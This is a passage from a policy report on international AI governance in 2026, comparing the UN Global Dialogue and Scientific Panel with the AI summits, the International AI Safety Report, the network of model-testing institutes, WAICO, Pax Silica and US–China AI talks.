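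The summary does not commit any government, including the co-chairs' own, to anything. The United Nations describes the four areas as the co-chairs' observations and "not a negotiated outcome document", so a government that dislikes a passage can point out that it never agreed to it. The voluntary norms for cyberspace have slightly more force because governments agreed to them and can cite them against one another.

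The summary needed no approval, so a single objection couldn't block it, as has happened to many texts on biological weapons. It records governments' positions, and the next co-chairs can use it as a starting point. It could have been bolder, for example by listing as a proposal every measure that a substantial group of governments supported.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs for a text that included red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these prohibitions is among the four areas of convergence. The ban on lethal uses would have exceeded the Dialogue's civilian mandate, but the others would not necessarily have.

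### Promises made on the side

The more practical results in Geneva came from outside the summary. Guterres called on companies to sign an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not release a child-accessible system without child-specific testing and independent oversight. They should prevent their AI from making sexual images of children, and their systems should connect a child in distress with human help. Unlike the four areas of convergence, these rules are specific enough for an outsider to check, but they bind only companies that accept them.

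Guterres also announced a network for AI capacity-building and pressed for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. More than 20 governments had already nominated national centres for the network. The UN says an online hub displayed more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives". That total doesn't show how many were new or how many were funded.

The UN may have room to improve coordination among its own agencies first. A UNESCO official told delegates that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives. Only 87 of these, or 14 per cent, involved more than one body.

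### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

The best argument for a worldwide forum is that AI affects countries that had no say in building it. Rich countries' clubs such as the G7 can agree faster, but a government excluded from them has little reason to regard their rules as its own. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the UN's advantage is bringing all countries together on formally equal terms, along with companies and civil society. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe called Geneva the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance.

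De Mooij also recognises that including everyone makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence in Geneva are evidence of this, because they are so general that a government could accept them all and change nothing. Others in the July discussion found the talks abstract and doubted that the UN could achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues.

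However, universal membership doesn't fully explain the vague result. The summary didn't require consensus, so the co-chairs were free to decide what it said. They seem to have been cautious because they wanted to keep every government taking part, including those that objected to the whole process. Caution was reasonable for a first session, since a walkout by a major power might have ended the Dialogue, but it becomes harder to defend with each session that produces only general statements.

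Broad participation can make an agreement more legitimate, but the Geneva meeting produced no agreement, and a three-minute speech gives a participant little influence. The meeting could stay open to all while smaller groups use it to make commitments. For instance, governments that are ready could adopt common rules on child safety, and others could join later. The most reluctant members would then not hold up the rest, though a group without the leading AI powers would face the same limits as the treaty on landmines.

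### The road to New York

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the New York session on 3 and 4 May 2027. Gill's office takes over coordinating the secretariat from the ITU and UNESCO.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had, because they must get governments to agree on the common understandings in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. They also have less time to prepare, with about six and a half months between their appointment and the session, compared with the eight months the UN counts for Geneva. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the official page for the session, lists the dates and co-chairs but no timetable for the consultations. Guterres, who championed both bodies, leaves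 office at the end of December.

De Mooij recommends in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, a 2026 piece for the Center on International Cooperation, that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations and plan the session. This would correct the first cycle's main timing problem. The Panel's briefs on loss of control and on capacity are already available, so governments can discuss them well before May. If they wait for the Panel's 2027 report, it may again arrive after they have settled the agenda.

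Governments could probably reach an understanding most easily on child protection, since it features in the summary and few of them want to be seen opposing it. An understanding on methods for testing AI models would do more for safety. In Geneva, the Group of Friends called for governments to share risk-assessment tools and safety-testing data, and Guterres wanted common ways to evaluate risk. Singapore is already working with international standards bodies on how to test generative AI, and Germany plans an institute to evaluate advanced systems.

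Agreeing on common test methods is largely a coordination problem, because a developer or regulator gains from using the same method as others. Governments could therefore make progress without any power to punish. Sharing the results would be harder, since companies hold most of them and may not want rivals to see them. Even an understanding limited to methods would need to specify who develops them and by when, so that others could later check whether governments had kept to it. The United States might still object, since it said in 2025 that governments did not need to agree on common understandings.

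The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The UN calls it a recurring annual mechanism, and Gill told the opening session that it could not stop after one or two rounds. But resolution 79/325 names no session after New York, and the experts in the July discussion understood the mandate to cover only one more meeting. Panel members' terms run until 2029, so unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue during the 2027 review, the Panel could spend its last year and a half producing reports for a forum that no longer meets.

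## AI summits, the Safety Report and rival groupings

If the Global Dialogue ends after New York, governments will still have many other forums for discussing AI. Since 2023 they have held four large summits, commissioned a scientific report, linked their testing institutes and formed several groupings, most led by the United States or China. These forums are smaller or looser than the UN bodies, but some produced results sooner.

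### Four summits in just over two years

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It dealt mainly with severe risks from the most capable models, and the governments present declared that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Later hosts added other topics to the agenda.

| Summit | Main subject | Who backed the text | New promises |
|---|---|---|---|
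| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A shared scientific report; government testing of new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Company safety frameworks; work on common risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs, energy and public-interest AI | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Funding for public-interest AI |
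| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary sharing of usage data and testing in more languages, by companies |

The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the agenda and nobody is responsible for following up on commitments made at the previous summit. In Seoul, governments said they would develop shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The thresholds would have described the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. This plan is the closest the summits have come to the common danger line in Barrett's model.

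Britain declined to sign in Paris because it thought the text was unclear about global governance and did not address hard questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which called for very little action by governments. Support for the summit texts has roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, while their safety content has become thinner. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

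### What companies did after Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. In Seoul, 16 AI developers, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would state what level of severe risk it considered intolerable, how it would test whether a model was approaching that level, and what it would do then. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included the leading American companies and China's Zhipu.

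The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Twenty had promised to publish one by February of that year, so a sizeable minority seems to have missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have prompted those. They more plausibly influenced companies that followed later.

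The frameworks were poor by the standards of other dangerous industries. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them in 2025 against 65 criteria for managing risk, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company can also publish a framework and then ignore it. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments.

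The promise not to develop a model that is too risky is the hardest to keep, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had made an unusually strong public commitment to safety, rewrote its framework and dropped its unconditional promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short. Its leaders argued that a pause by one company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead, which is the free-riding problem that theory predicts.

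California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, nevertheless requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects one too. Binding rules followed the voluntary practice within about 18 months, which is the sequence that supporters of starting with non-binding commitments hope for. But the summits had no means of making the promises binding, and the rules came from California and the EU, which already had the power to make them.

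### The Safety Report as a second kind of assessment

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted an assessment of the science, and Yoshua Bengio's team delivered an interim version six months later, in May 2024. The team published the first full edition in January 2025, two shorter updates in October and November 2025, and the second edition in February 2026. The UN took longer. Governments promised the UN Scientific Panel in September 2024, and the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026.

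Governments' nominees can point out errors and omissions in drafts of the Safety Report but can't change the text themselves, an arrangement that neither the IPCC nor the UN Panel uses. Outside specialists read early drafts. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations then reviews a combined draft, as do senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. The writers consider all these comments but have "full discretion" over the text.

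| | UN Scientific Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | 2023 summit |
| Experts | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | More than 30 writers under one chair |
| Governments' part in the text | No formal step | Nominees comment, writers decide |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI |
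| Outside review | None described for the preliminary report | Specialists, companies and civil society |
| Staff | Mostly from UN bodies | British government institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |
| Policy recommendations | None allowed | None made |

This arrangement avoids the IPCC's worst problem and still gives officials an early look at findings they may have to act on, but it doesn't guarantee their support. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, as having nominees on its advisory panel. The list includes China but not Russia or the United States, which had a representative on the panel for the first edition. The list may be incomplete, since the report introduces it with the word "including", but the American absence is consistent with *TIME*'s report in February 2026 that the US government had declined to back the second edition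 after giving feedback on earlier drafts.

American science was still well represented. Researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon helped write the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. A country's experts can evidently keep contributing to an assessment after it loses their government's support, as the IPCC has also found.

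The Safety Report has two weaknesses that the UN Panel does not share. Its list of nominating countries leaves out more than 160 UN members, so many governments could fairly say the report is not theirs. It also depends heavily on Britain, whose AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. If the British government lost interest, it could probably end the report.

In 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed running a broad UN assessment alongside a narrower independent one, which is roughly what now exists. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the Safety Report by leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the Panel's work. The two assessments are less independent than they look because Bengio chairs both. This makes it easy to divide the work, but a government that distrusts his judgment on severe risks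 won't get a separate opinion by reading the other report.

The evidence of influence on law is also somewhat stronger for the Safety Report than for the younger UN Panel. Experts at the July 2026 discussion described by Tanner and colleagues said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents drew partly on the report. They also said that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic effects) appear in Chinese AI law. The Chinese example is weaker evidence, because the categories are obvious enough that lawmakers could have arrived at them independently.

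### Governments that test models together

After Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and other governments followed. In November 2024 ten of these governments formed a network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China has never joined. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name.

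The network's main job is to make test results comparable. This is difficult because small choices in how a test is run can change the result greatly. Suppose an AI agent has a one in five chance of breaking into a computer system each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister who sees only the figures could think that one institute has found a dangerous model and the other a fairly harmless one.

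In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that minor differences in method made their results hard to reproduce. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. Agreeing on test methods is mainly a coordination problem, so the network doesn't need the power to punish anyone. The network also produces new evidence, which the UN Panel has no mandate to do.

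The institutes can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it voluntarily or a government requires it to. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives only a consulting role to the standards agency that houses the American institute. They consider it unclear whether this process will be connected to the institute's agreements. If the most revealing tests move into a classified process, the other nine members may learn less from their American partner.

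Another danger is the emergence of incompatible test methods, which would undo the main advantage of having a common one. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched its own initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks internationally. Some participants in the July discussion thought that the United States and China might also split over standards for AI agents.

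In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the summits' most tangible innovations and wants it linked to the UN Panel, so that a wider group of countries helps decide what to measure. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, whose members include large technology companies, and co-led the session on safety in Geneva. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes a looser federation of national and regional institutes with common categories for reporting incidents. It argues that technical cooperation can begin while political agreement remains slow. The testing exercises support this, at least among governments that were already friendly.

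### Three clubs

China has gone furthest in building an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report on a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, states that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The ministry's spokesman said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South.

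WAICO will rest on a ratified agreement, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the UN Panel or the Global Dialogue. A ratified agreement can still require little of its members, and WAICO's published aims, to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are as general as the areas of convergence in Geneva. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about optics than commitments. They also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. WAICO could still become useful if it pays for training and computing power, which many governments asked for in Geneva.

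The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and AI equipment. Its founding declaration is non-binding. At a second summit in June 2026, ten new partners brought the number of signatories to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica has little to do with safety, but to speed up shipments it plans a system for certifying where chips and minerals come from, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs. A reliable record of where advanced chips go would also be a useful starting point for verifying limits on computing power, if governments ever agreed on any.

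According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, after the US government held back one of Anthropic's. Others asked what the initiative had to offer without a public plan. Its first grants, of $1 million to $50 million each, are small for an effort to reorganise global supply chains.

The Group of Seven (G7) started earlier, launching the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers and later a reporting framework, run by the OECD, in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage risks. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. A month later, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit did not mention the process, which suggests that the leaders of a small group may lose interest as quickly as they agree. At the summit, the leaders discussed supply chains,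 infrastructure and sharing information on incidents, adopted commitments on child safety, and had a working lunch with the heads of several AI companies.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American government objects to global institutions for AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" that required careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Castillo and Kurtenbach report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) that Trump also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to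 regulate AI.

China's position is almost the reverse. It supports the UN as the main channel, has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and is also building WAICO. China gives up little by doing this, because none of these bodies can limit what Chinese developers do. Nobody knows whether China would accept inspections or a limit on training, since no forum has put a concrete proposal to it.

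American opposition to global bodies has not prevented direct talks with China. The two governments held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, described by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". It does not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In China's account, summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

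The details were apparently still open two months later. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American side hoped to set up a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Exchanging test standards would partly make up for China's absence from the evaluators' network. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be difficult while the American government relies on voluntary access and opposes new rules.

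Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes the agreement in one place as covering "any military decisions" and in another as covering only major military operations. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone's choice of target. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. On the night after Bessent spoke, diplomats in Geneva were removing the prohibitions from a text on autonomous weapons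 that the United States had been expected to oppose.

It is therefore too early to count the Shenzhen understanding as a commitment, though the channel for incidents is more promising. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company from an American data centre, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was not an attack. Neither gains by misleading the other about a real accident, so even a non-binding arrangement could work, as hotlines did in the Cold War. Restraint in developing AI is harder to agree on, because a government that sees its lead as a safeguard will regard a joint slowdown as dangerous. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

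Still, these talks involve the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power, and in Barrett's model agreements are more likely to hold among so few states. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Resilience or a choice of easy forums

Political scientists disagree about whether overlapping institutions help. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of bodies on climate change could be more flexible than a single comprehensive treaty, because governments can make progress in one body when another is blocked. Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that such overlap mainly benefits powerful states, which can choose the forum that suits them and afford enough staff to follow every forum.

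| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Voted against the Panel's members, spoke in Geneva | Takes part |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Not on the list | On the list |
| Evaluators' network | Member | Not a member |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Not a member |
| G7 | Member | Not a member |
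| Bilateral dialogue | Takes part | Takes part |

The record on AI gives each side some support. Assessment has become more resilient, since the Safety Report could continue if the UN Panel lost its funding, and the Panel could continue if Britain stopped supporting the Safety Report. There are also plenty of regular meetings. But new forums have multiplied where cooperation was already easiest. There is only one established network for joint testing, and it would lose much of its value if the United States left, because most of the companies whose models its members want to test are American. No body exists to verify what governments promise, so overlap provides no backup there.

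None of these groups yet has rules that bind developers, so states cannot yet choose between them for the most lenient rules. The more immediate problem is that each power can cite its own group as proof that it is cooperating. Participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would push other countries towards choosing a side. Some have avoided this so far, including Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. This may be sensible for a country without leading developers, since it can seek chips from one group and training from the other.

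Following so many bodies takes considerable resources, though. Between mid-June and late July 2026, governments could attend the G7 in Évian, Pax Silica in Washington, the Global Dialogue and two other UN forums in Geneva, and a conference and a week of APEC meetings in China. The two other Geneva forums overlapped with the Dialogue. Small foreign ministries will struggle to cover them all, as small delegations did when the biological weapons talks split into parallel groups.

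One speaker in July suggested that the UN should coordinate existing groups instead of creating new frameworks. The Geneva session already had a segment called "Dialogue of Dialogues". In New York, the co-chairs could go further and ask each group to report what its members promised and what they have since done, which would give the summits the follow-up they lack. They could also ask the evaluators' network and the Chinese initiative to run the same test on the same openly available model and publish both results. This would require no treaty or access to company secrets, and it would show whether the two sides can at least agree on a measurement.
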